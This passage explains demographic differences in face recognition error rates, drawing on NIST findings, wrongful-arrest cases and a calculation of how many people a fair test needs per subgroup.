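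A false match rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but errors accumulate when a search compares one photograph with many. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 180 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone, even though the gallery contains four times as many men. Some search programs don't simply compare the photograph with each face in turn, and their false positive rates may grow more slowly with the size of the gallery.

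NIST attributes the differences to developers who do not train on diverse data or do not train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. This is an informed explanation, but NIST did not test it, because it evaluates finished algorithms without seeing how developers trained them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says more cautiously that under-representation in training data can cause such differences. It also says that poor lighting on dark skin mainly causes false negatives, whereas false positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs.

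Developers usually recommend a threshold based on their own trials. If those trials left out a group with a high false positive rate, the system will produce more false matches than its operator expects. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This increases false negatives, because a stricter threshold rejects more true matches for everyone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although video showed a suspect who was not. Differences in the software's accuracy between demographic groups only partly explain such cases. Police searches often return a fixed number of candidates, however low their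 scores are. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and an officer has to notice that none of them match.

### How many people a test needs

A developer should report error rates for each subgroup, including combinations such as darker-skinned women, and test enough people in each for the sampling error to be small. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, and an expected error rate e, the number of people needed in a group is about

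n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / m²

Measuring an error rate of around 10% to within two points either way requires 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² = 864 people. At that error rate, the margin is 3.6 points either way for the 270 darker-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and more than 12 points for the 22 in IJB-A.

A random sample needs about 17,300 people to include 864 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Recruiting 864 people from each group separately is much cheaper, and weighting the groups by their shares of the population then gives an overall score. Each group's 864 should be different people, because several photographs of one person are likely to produce the same error.

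The total still rises quickly as the groups get narrower. NIST's one-to-one tests divide people by two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth. At 864 people per group, those 50 groups would require 43,200 people. Measuring rare errors requires far larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false match rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent comparisons within that group with no false matches.
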